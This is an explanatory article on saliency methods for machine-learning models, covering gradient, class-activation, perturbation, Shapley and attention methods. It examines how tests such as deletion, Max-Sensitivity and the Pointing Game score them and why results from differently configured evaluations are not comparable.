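# Comparing saliency methods that were evaluated on different tests: the case for shared test suites

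## What is a saliency method, and what counts as a test of one?

A saliency method is a procedure that scores each feature of an input for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. The features are usually the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and the output is usually the model's score for one class, such as "goldfish". The scores for one input form a saliency map, which people often draw as a heatmap. Many researchers call these procedures feature attribution methods. Developers use the maps to find out why a model went wrong. For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a map to trace an image classifier's mistaken "cow" label for a photograph of sheep to a black sheep in the picture.

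Dozens of saliency methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same model and image. For *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues interviewed nine users and found that they tended to pick a method because it was popular or familiar. Test results would be a better guide, but two methods have seldom been evaluated on the same tests. A test is a fixed procedure that turns saliency maps into a score or a verdict about the method, and the formula it uses is called its metric.

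### The main families of methods

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features and $f(x)$ for the output under study.

The vanilla gradient is the simplest method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and uses the size of each weight to measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. The map is therefore $M_i = |\partial f / \partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly a tiny change in pixel $i$ affects the output.

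Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient varies sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they averaged it over $n$ noisy copies of the image: $M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k)$, where each $\epsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The user chooses $\sigma$ and $n$. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

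Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the only feature there is has made all the difference. Their remedy is to pick a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of features, often a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

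$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_t)\, dt$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each show where some pattern occurs. Class activation methods combine these grids into a saliency map. Grad-CAM weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score averaged over that grid, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero: $M = \max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map has the same resolution as the grids, which had 7 × 7 cells in several of the networks compared in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). Software then stretches the map to the size of the image.

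Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. Occlusion, which comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a patch across the image and records how far the output falls at each position. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible: $M_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m^{(n)})\, m_i^{(n)}$, where $m^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th mask and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. LIME switches patches of similar neighbouring pixels on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. It uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

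Shapley-based methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. A feature's score is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

$$M_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP is a group of methods that approximate it, for instance by regression on a sample of sets. Expected Gradients is both a SHAP method and a gradient method. It averages integrated gradients over many baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data, $M_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',t}\big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z_t)\big]$,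 with $z_t$ as before and $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Attention-based methods apply to transformers. These networks split the input into tokens (image patches or pieces of words), and each layer $L$ computes a matrix $A_L$ of weights for how much each token draws on every other. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices through the layers, $R_L = \frac{1}{2}(A_L + I)R_{L-1}$, where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for information that bypasses attention. The saliency map is the final matrix's row for the token used for classification. Many newer vision transformers have no such token, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply rollout to only one of their eight networks.

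### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Saliency maps are hard to test directly because there is normally no correct map to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues gave this as their reason for judging maps by eye. People can outline the cow in a photograph, but the outline only shows where the cow is, and the network may have relied on the grass.

Complete knowledge of the model would not settle the matter either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley rule gives each feature half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Although they were promoting a method of their own, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between the two is somewhat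 subjective. A single method can also give different answers for different baselines. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients yields $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$. None of these differences comes from an error, because "importance" is not a single quantity until someone specifies what a missing feature looks like and how to divide joint effects.

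Researchers can partly check a saliency map by training a model so that they know which part of the input it relies on. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made pictures with an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the image and one that relied on the caption. A good map should highlight the half its network relied on. This test doesn't provide a correct score for each pixel, and it covers only models made for the purpose.

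Tests therefore measure proxies, properties that a good map should have. The cause of a bad result can be hard to identify. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, or from side effects of altering the input.

### Five tests, step by step

Deletion tests faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on. In the version by Petsiuk and colleagues, the evaluator ranks the pixels by saliency and records the model's probability for the class. The evaluator then overwrites the pixels with a replacement value, starting from the top of the ranking, and records the probability after each step until no original pixels remain. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower area is better, because it means the probability fell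 sharply early on. Only the order of the pixels affects the result, not the size of their saliency scores. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour as the replacement value and rejected blur, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ResNet-50, they measured areas of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

Max-Sensitivity is a test of robustness. The evaluator computes the map for an input, draws several other inputs within a small distance $r$ of it, computes a map for each, and keeps the largest difference from the original map:

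$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|M(y) - M(x)\|$$

A lower score is better. The score from a random sample is at most the true worst case, so drawing more inputs can raise it but not lower it. Nishankar and colleagues drew three inputs per image. As Yeh and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same meaningless map for every input would score a perfect zero, and a change in the map may be justified if the model's output changes sharply near $x$. The test therefore makes sense only alongside a test of faithfulness.

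The Pointing Game tests localization. People draw a box around the object in each image, and the method gets a hit if the highest-scoring pixel in its map lies inside the box. The result is the share of hits, averaged over the object classes. It should be reported with the chance level. In the images of Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a randomly placed point would score 0.59. The Pointing Game also assumes that the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road under them, a map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

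Complexity tests measure how widely a map spreads its scores. Nishankar and colleagues compute sparseness with a Gini-style coefficient, after the index that economists use for inequality of income. In the standard form of that index, the evaluator takes the absolute scores, sorts them from smallest to largest as $s_1, \dots, s_d$, and computes

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}(2i - d - 1)\,s_i}{d \sum_i s_i}$$

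The result is 0 if all features have the same score and $1 - 1/d$ if only one feature has a nonzero score. The formula doesn't use the model, so although a sparse map is easier to read, a high result doesn't show that the map is right.

Weight randomization checks whether the map depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate the idea with $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. For a deep network, they replace the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the top, until the whole network is random. In a separate version they randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others. At each stage they compute a new map and measure its similarity to the original by rank correlation and two measures of visual likeness. Maps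 from the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed nearly the same even when the whole network was random. The choice of similarity measure matters a good deal. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, but the absolute scores still resembled the original map.

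### A deletion test by hand

A linear model with four features, weights $w = (4, 3, 2, 1)$ and no constant term gives the output $4 + 6 + 8 + 3 = 21$ for the input $x = (1, 2, 4, 3)$.

Two saliency maps are reasonable here. The weight map, which Simonyan and colleagues would use, takes the size of each weight and gives $(4, 3, 2, 1)$. The contribution map multiplies each weight by its input and gives $(4, 6, 8, 3)$. Smilkov and colleagues note that in a linear model one can sensibly regard this product as the feature's contribution to the total. From highest to lowest, the weight map ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, and the contribution map ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4.

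We remove the features one at a time in each order, once replacing them with zeros and once with their averages in the data, which in this example are $(0, 1, 3, 2)$. For the weight map with zeros, the outputs are 21, 17, 11, 3 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is $\frac{1}{4}(\frac{21}{2} + 17 + 11 + 3 + \frac{0}{2}) = 10.375$. We calculate the other rows the same way.

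| Map | Replacement value | Output after removing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 features | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight map | zero | 21, 17, 11, 3, 0 | 10.375 |
| Contribution map | zero | 21, 13, 7, 3, 0 | 8.375 |
| Weight map | average | 21, 17, 14, 12, 11 | 14.75 |
| Contribution map | average | 21, 19, 16, 12, 11 | 15.75 |

The contribution map scores better when features are replaced with zeros, but the weight map scores better when they are replaced with averages, even though the model, the input and both maps stay the same. Replacing feature $i$ by $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the area is smallest when the largest drops come first. With zeros, the drops are $(4, 6, 8, 3)$. With averages, they are $(4, 3, 2, 1)$, because every feature in this input is exactly one unit above its average.

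For a linear model, integrated gradients also computes these drops if its baseline equals the replacement value, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. No other map can then score better on deletion, so for this model the choice of replacement value determines which map wins. The result is less clear-cut for deep networks, but testing them by deletion still requires choosing a replacement value.

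The weight map is the same for every input, so its Max-Sensitivity is 0, while the contribution map can change by up to $4r$. The weight map is also slightly sparser, at 0.25 compared with 0.20 for the contribution map.

### What has to be fixed before a score means anything

The statement that a method "scored 8.375 on deletion" therefore means little on its own. To interpret it, a reader needs to know five things.

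- The settings of the method: the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad, the baseline for integrated gradients, the layer for Grad-CAM, the number of masks and the random seed for RISE. These can decide the outcome. Boggust and colleagues describe an X-ray in which black pixels mark a fracture. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for those pixels, and integrated gradients gives the fracture no importance at all.
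- The model, meaning its architecture and the particular set of trained weights.
- The data: which inputs, how many, and how the evaluator resized and scaled them. Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 images, at 224 × 224 pixels, for every method.
- The output explained. It may be the class that the model predicted or the class that is correct, and it may be the raw class score or the probability. The difference is real, because a pixel can raise the probability of "cow" merely by lowering the score for "sheep".
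- The settings of the test. For deletion these are the replacement value and the number of features removed per step, for Max-Sensitivity the radius and the number of samples, for weight randomization the layers and the similarity measure. They include any treatment of the map before scoring: Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. Without a common scale, doubling all the scores in a map would double its Max-Sensitivity and leave its deletion score untouched.

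## How often have two saliency methods taken the same test?

Two saliency methods have seldom been evaluated on the same test, as far as published results show. For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues systematically surveyed 25 methods and 33 published evaluations and arranged the results in a grid with one column per method and one row per test. The grid has 25 × 33 = 825 cells, and its columns form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of methods that a user might want to compare.

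### The grid of 25 methods and 33 tests

Boggust and colleagues grouped the tests by the property each one checks.

| Group | What the tests check | Tests | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | Whether the map responds properly to changes in the input (includes deletion and Max-Sensitivity) | 15 | 375 |
| Label sensitivity | Whether the map responds to changes in the labels | 2 | 50 |
| Model sensitivity | Whether the map responds to changes in the model (includes weight randomization) | 8 | 200 |
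| Minimality | Whether the map highlights only a few features | 3 | 75 |
| Perceptual correspondence | Whether the pattern a person sees in the map means something (includes the Pointing Game) | 5 | 125 |

Nearly every row draws on a single paper, so two methods with results in the same row have usually taken the test in the same experiment, and a reader can compare their scores in that paper. But each paper tested only some of the methods. A paper that tests $k$ methods fills $k$ of the 25 cells in its row but covers only $k(k-1)/2$ of the 300 possible pairs. With five methods, it fills a fifth of the row but covers 10 pairs, or about 3%.

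The tests of label sensitivity have results for eight methods, so at most 28 of the 300 pairs share a test. The tests of model sensitivity have results for 11 methods, which gives at most 55 pairs. For the other 245 pairs, no test in the grid shows which of the two methods responds better to a change in the model. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP have no results in either group of tests. For LIME, the ten cells that would show whether its maps depend on what the model has learned are all empty.

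The choice of columns hides further gaps. All the SHAP methods share one column, although a result for one might not hold for another. None of the 25 columns is for an attention-based method.

### Pass, fail, inconclusive or not tested

Boggust and colleagues read what each paper reported about each method and recorded a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result in the grid, rather than a score. They left the cell grey if the paper had not tested the method.

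Boggust and colleagues describe this sorting as partly subjective. Many papers compare methods only with one another, which does not show whether any of them is good enough to pass. For example, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM in Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test, but on that result alone, one could pass both methods, fail both, or pass only RISE. Some papers include a control, such as a map with random scores. In those cases, Boggust and colleagues used the control as the passing threshold, because a method that does no better than random scores has clearly failed.

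The marks also don't show which of two methods did better if both pass a test, and an inconclusive mark fills a cell without showing whether the method passed. For this reason, Boggust and colleagues want each method's card to include a written summary of the results. The grid is a more reliable record of which tests people have run than of which methods are good.

### Well-tested and neglected methods

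The filled cells are unevenly spread. Boggust and colleagues give integrated gradients as an example of a heavily evaluated method and sufficient input subsets (SIS) as a neglected one. SIS comes from *What Made You Do This?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) and looks for the smallest set of pixels from which the model still confidently gives the same output.

Grad-CAM is among the best-known saliency methods, yet Boggust and colleagues found that researchers had tested it less rigorously for input sensitivity than integrated gradients. A user who sees that integrated gradients has passed more tests could therefore mistake a difference in testing for a difference in quality.

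XRAI, from a 2019 paper of the same name by Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, is a more extreme case. It divides the image into regions and adds up the pixel scores in each one. The pixel scores usually come from integrated gradients, an older method, but that method's test results don't automatically apply to XRAI, because adding up scores by region changes the order of the pixels and so can change the deletion score.

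The public repository for *Saliency Cards* uses XRAI as its example of a method with missing evaluations. In February 2026, its front page still said that XRAI had not been tested for input sensitivity. All 15 of XRAI's cells in that group, the largest, are therefore empty, so it cannot be compared with any of the other 24 methods on input sensitivity. Boggust and colleagues suggest running these tests as an easy way to contribute, and they list other methods with missing evaluations in the repository's issue tracker.

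An entry in such a list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list depends on volunteers reporting results and someone may have run a test without telling the maintainers. Still, larger projects have not filled these gaps. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 17 saliency methods on 20 tests in a benchmark called LATEC, but did not include XRAI, SIS or RISE.

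### Eighteen earlier comparisons

Klein and colleagues also reviewed 18 earlier studies that had evaluated saliency methods. Their unit was the whole study, which may contain several tests. For each study, they recorded how many methods and metrics it used, and whether its results for each method were positive, neutral or negative on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They combined all of the study's metrics for each criterion into one verdict.

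Most of the table is empty. The studies typically used one or two metrics per criterion, and some used none and judged the maps by eye. A few methods appear repeatedly, and Klein and colleagues call them "evergreen": the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and input × gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient. Only two of the studies included attention-based methods. All 18 used images, and Klein and colleagues found no comparable studies of three-dimensional scans or point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space.

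Coverage also varied between criteria. Most evaluations of complexity were qualitative, and only studies that introduced their own complexity metric measured it. The survey of metrics in *Saliency-Bench* (2023) similarly lists tests of agreement with human judgement and tests of faithfulness as common, and tests of stability as less commonly adopted. Two methods are therefore more likely to have a deletion test in common than a robustness test.

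The studies reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM, depending on how the researchers had set up the evaluation. This problem differs from an empty cell because Grad-CAM had been tested repeatedly. But the studies used different models, data, metrics and competing methods, so the extra results did not give a clearer answer.

None of the 18 earlier studies included Expected Gradients, which later ranked near the top for faithfulness and robustness in LATEC. A reader choosing the best method from any of those studies, even a careful one, could not have picked it.

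### Has evaluation practice changed?

The grid and the table of studies both leave out papers that ran no test. Many papers introduce a method and show a few maps that look convincing, but don't test the method. Each of these papers would add an empty column to the grid.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning a handful of examples, and one in five included an evaluation with users. These figures cover all kinds of explanation method, so the shares for saliency methods alone could differ.

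Researchers now have many more tests to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) identified 362 publications on metrics that can evaluate explanations without human participants. They merged metrics that work in similar ways, which left 41 groups. Nauta and colleagues had listed 28, but the two reviews grouped metrics differently, so the difference is not a count of new metrics. Most of the other reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues compared with their own were narrower, and many covered only one field or type of explanation.

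In a grid like the one in *Saliency Cards*, every new test adds a row of 25 cells, and its inventors usually fill only a few. The share of filled cells can therefore fall even as more results are published.

It is less clear whether authors' habits have improved. Dembinsky and colleagues write that researchers still evaluate explanations inconsistently and seldom systematically, citing a dozen works published between 2018 and 2024, including the review by Nauta and colleagues. The complaint has evidently lasted, but it isn't a second measurement to compare with the one-in-three figure. The evidence indicates that more tests are available, but not whether the typical paper introducing a saliency method in 2025 or 2026 uses more of them than one from 2020.

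### Why the cells stay empty

The authors of a new method choose which tests it takes, and they often design those tests too. This cause is well documented. At least eight of the 33 tests in the *Saliency Cards* grid come from papers that also introduced one of the 25 methods:

- Sundararajan and colleagues proposed completeness, linearity and implementation invariance along with integrated gradients. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same map.
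- Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion along with RISE, as well as its counterpart, insertion, which adds the most salient pixels first and looks for a rapid rise in the output.
- Carter and colleagues proposed sufficiency and minimality along with SIS.
- Smilkov and colleagues' comparison of how sharp the maps look accompanied SmoothGrad.

These tests tend to suit the methods they were introduced with. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by construction, and a method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of pixels should do well on sufficiency and minimality. This can happen in good faith, since someone who thinks a good map should have a certain property will naturally build a method that has it and a test for it. But the tests in one paper then reflect one idea of what a map is for, and the next paper is likely to use different tests.

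Even papers that set out to evaluate existing methods usually cover only part of the field, as Boggust and colleagues point out. The evergreen methods in Klein and colleagues' table show which part tends to get covered. We can only infer why. Evaluators may want to include methods that readers know, and each new comparison then makes those methods better known. Convenience probably also plays a role, since all four evergreen methods are available in Captum, a widely used software library, whereas Boggust and colleagues had to get SIS and RISE from code published by the methods' authors. But convenience cannot be the whole explanation, because Captum also includes Expected Gradients, under the name Gradient SHAP.

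Timing accounts for other gaps. The paper that introduced occlusion in 2013 could not have reported a deletion score, because deletion dates from 2018. Adebayo and colleagues published their randomization tests in 2018, so they could not have tested five of the 25 methods in the grid, which appeared in 2019 or 2020: SIS, XRAI, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM. When a method and a test were published at different times, their cell stays empty until someone runs the test on that method.

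Some cells cannot be filled. Klein and colleagues could not run attention-based methods on convolutional networks, and for point clouds they ranked only 14 of their 17 methods, leaving out the three class activation methods. They also excluded localization tests, partly because these need hand-drawn boxes. A count of missing evaluations should separate these impossible cells from the ones nobody has tried yet, which a grid with a single grey colour for "not tested" does not do.

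Incentives are probably another cause, but the evidence is only indirect. Running a five-year-old test on a six-year-old method produces one number and no new idea, so the result is hard to publish. Developers have a reason to evaluate their own methods, and some told Boggust and colleagues that thorough documentation might help with adoption. Nobody has the same interest in a rival's method, or in one whose developers have moved on to other work. The XRAI entry fits this explanation. The gap was public, the tests already existed, and the maintainers had asked for help, yet their front page still listed the gap almost three years after *Saliency Cards* came out. But it may also be simply that few people who could run the tests saw the request.

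## Why can results from different tests not be set side by side?

Choosing between two methods by comparing scores from different papers can lead to the wrong choice even if neither paper contains a mistake, because the evaluations may differ in details that affect the scores. The scores often look comparable, for example when both are between 0 and 1 and come from tests with the same name, and readers may rely on them if nobody has compared the methods directly.

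### Two versions of the Pointing Game

The original Pointing Game checks only whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box. An energy-based version uses the whole map and the object's exact outline. If $S$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, the score for one image is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} M_i}{\sum_i M_i},$$

the share of the map's total that falls on the object.

Nishankar and colleagues ran both versions on Swin-B, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on the box version and 0.51 on the energy-based version. The vanilla gradient scored lower on both, with 0.62 and 0.29. But if one paper reported only Grad-CAM's 0.51 and another reported only the gradient's 0.62, both as "Pointing Game" results, a reader comparing the two numbers would pick the gradient.

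The main reason is that the two versions have different chance levels. Random points scored 0.61 on the box version. The outlines cover 18% of the picture on average, so a random map scores 0.18 on the energy-based version. The gradient's 0.62 is therefore within sampling error of chance for 1,000 images, while Grad-CAM's 0.51 is nearly three times its chance level.

A common repair is to rescale each score $s$ so that chance level $c$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

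$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

| Method on Swin-B | Box version | Corrected | Energy-based version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The correction puts Grad-CAM's 0.40 well above the gradient's 0.03, which fixes the reader's mistake. But a reader who compares SmoothGrad's corrected box score of 0.46 with Grad-CAM's corrected energy score of 0.40 would still choose SmoothGrad, although Grad-CAM beat it on both tests.

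The formula for chance correction lines up the two ends of the scale but not the points in between. Getting one pixel into a large box is much easier than getting all of a map's scores inside an outline, and no method scored above 0.60 on the energy-based version with any of the eight networks. Correcting for chance is a sound way to check whether a method does better than guessing, and it helps when two papers used the same version on images with objects of different sizes. A corrected comparison between the two versions can be trusted only when one method is near chance and the other is far above it.

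### Different properties under one name

Two tests can also measure different properties even if researchers call them both tests of faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied saliency methods to features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, instead of to its input. They trained a linear classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, then used each method to score how important each feature was to the classifier. Finally, they strengthened 116 features one at a time and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

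They compared the scores with these effects in two ways. The importance comparison ignores the signs and tests whether high-scoring features had large effects. The direction comparison keeps the signs, so it also tests whether the scores predict which way the preference moved. On importance, SHAP's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the classifier's plain weights. On direction, the correlation was −0.05 for SHAP and 0.41 for the weights. Only the 0.26 and the 0.41 differed reliably from zero after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore looks better in a paper that reports importance, and the weights look better in one that reports direction, even though both papers could truthfully call their measure "faithfulness".

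### Replacement values, steps and thresholds

Tests with the same name and formula can still have different settings. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods, using 11 ways to replace the deleted pixels, including single colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement when they tested a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 images, and it was similarly unstable for a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were steadier, although about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the model had learned from.

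Picard and colleagues also proved which methods each replacement value favours when the model is linear. When the evaluator replaces features with zeros, input × gradient, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all get the best possible deletion score. When the evaluator adds uniform noise to the features instead, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad score best, because the noise changes the output by an amount that depends on the weight but not on $x_i$. Other researchers had proposed the SRG metric to make rankings agree across replacement values, but Picard and colleagues found that the rankings still did not fully agree once they included more methods and replacement values.

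The size and shape of each removal also affect the results. In the four-feature example, with zeros as the replacement value, removing two features at a time instead of one changes the same weight map's area from 10.375 to 10.75. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can reveal information about the class, which strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests.

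Some localization tests add another setting, a threshold that turns the saliency map into a highlighted region. The evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above the threshold. The score, called intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the kept region and the object overlap, divided by the total area they cover. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) computed IoU for seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to recognise melanoma. Five of the methods are enough to show the effect of the threshold.

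| Method | IoU at threshold 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |

LIME rose from fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 to first at 0.7. Its score did not change, probably because its maps contained only two values, so every threshold selected the same region. The other methods' scores fell as the threshold rose and their regions shrank. Comparing scores from different thresholds is even riskier. Guided integrated gradients scored 0.151 at 0.3 and XRAI scored 0.148 at 0.7, but XRAI scored far higher than guided integrated gradients at every threshold in the table.

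Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that figure describes a change in score, not rank. It comes from ordinary integrated gradients, which came last at all three thresholds, even though its IoU was above its threshold-free score at a threshold of 0.3 and far below it at 0.7.

To avoid picking a single threshold, Aksoy proposes a threshold-free score, which is the area under the curve of IoU against the threshold, computed at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI came first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. Giving every threshold equal weight is still a choice, however. The area is also on a different scale from the IoU. LIME's IoU is 0.1565 at every threshold, but its area is 0.1409 because the range of thresholds is only 0.9 wide. A reader who compared the two numbers would see a 10% drop that comes entirely from the change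 of scale.

### Different models and images

The same test can rank methods differently on different images. When Aksoy split the skin photographs by lesion size, a variant of integrated gradients called Blur IG came second of the seven methods on small lesions and sixth on large ones, though its score was 0.096 in both groups. Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, which moved it from sixth place to third. Two papers on skin lesions could therefore disagree about these two methods only because one used more close-up photographs.

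The choice of model matters just as much. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays. They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM, to highlight regions of each image, and measured how much those regions overlapped between an early stage of training and a later one, after the networks' inner layers had been fine-tuned. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

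| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM's maps were more stable than Grad-CAM++'s on every network. But if one paper reported Grad-CAM++ on DenseNet201 (0.690) and another reported LayerCAM on ResNet50V2 (0.519), Grad-CAM++ would appear more stable. The most stable network also depended on the method, with InceptionV3 ranking first under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together. They compared only two closely related methods on one medical task, but they cite earlier work in which the ranking of eight methods varied with the architecture and the dataset.

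### Probabilities or raw scores

Two methods may also be explaining different outputs of the same model. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derived how the gradients of the two are related. Their formula can be rearranged as

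$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A class's probability depends only on the differences between logits, so a pixel that raises every logit equally has no effect on it. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cow" and "sheep" a probability of 50% each. Pixel A raises both logits at a rate of 5. Pixel B raises the "cow" logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the "sheep" logit at the same rate. A gradient map of the "cow" logit scores the pixels 5 and 1, but a map of the "cow" probability scores them 0 and 0.5. A deletion test would remove the pixels in opposite orders for the two maps.

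Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can produce the same probabilities but very different logit maps, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a similar result for Grad-CAM. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the logit map for the chosen class and the logit maps for the other classes.

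Researchers disagree about which output to explain. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, because a network's training depends on them. But they suggest that logits may work better for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the probability is close to 1.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern. A good saliency map for that class should highlight the pattern. They tested nine methods on three datasets and found that class activation methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. The difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew. Taking the absolute values of the scores consistently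 improved the results of plain gradient methods but hardly changed Grad-CAM's.

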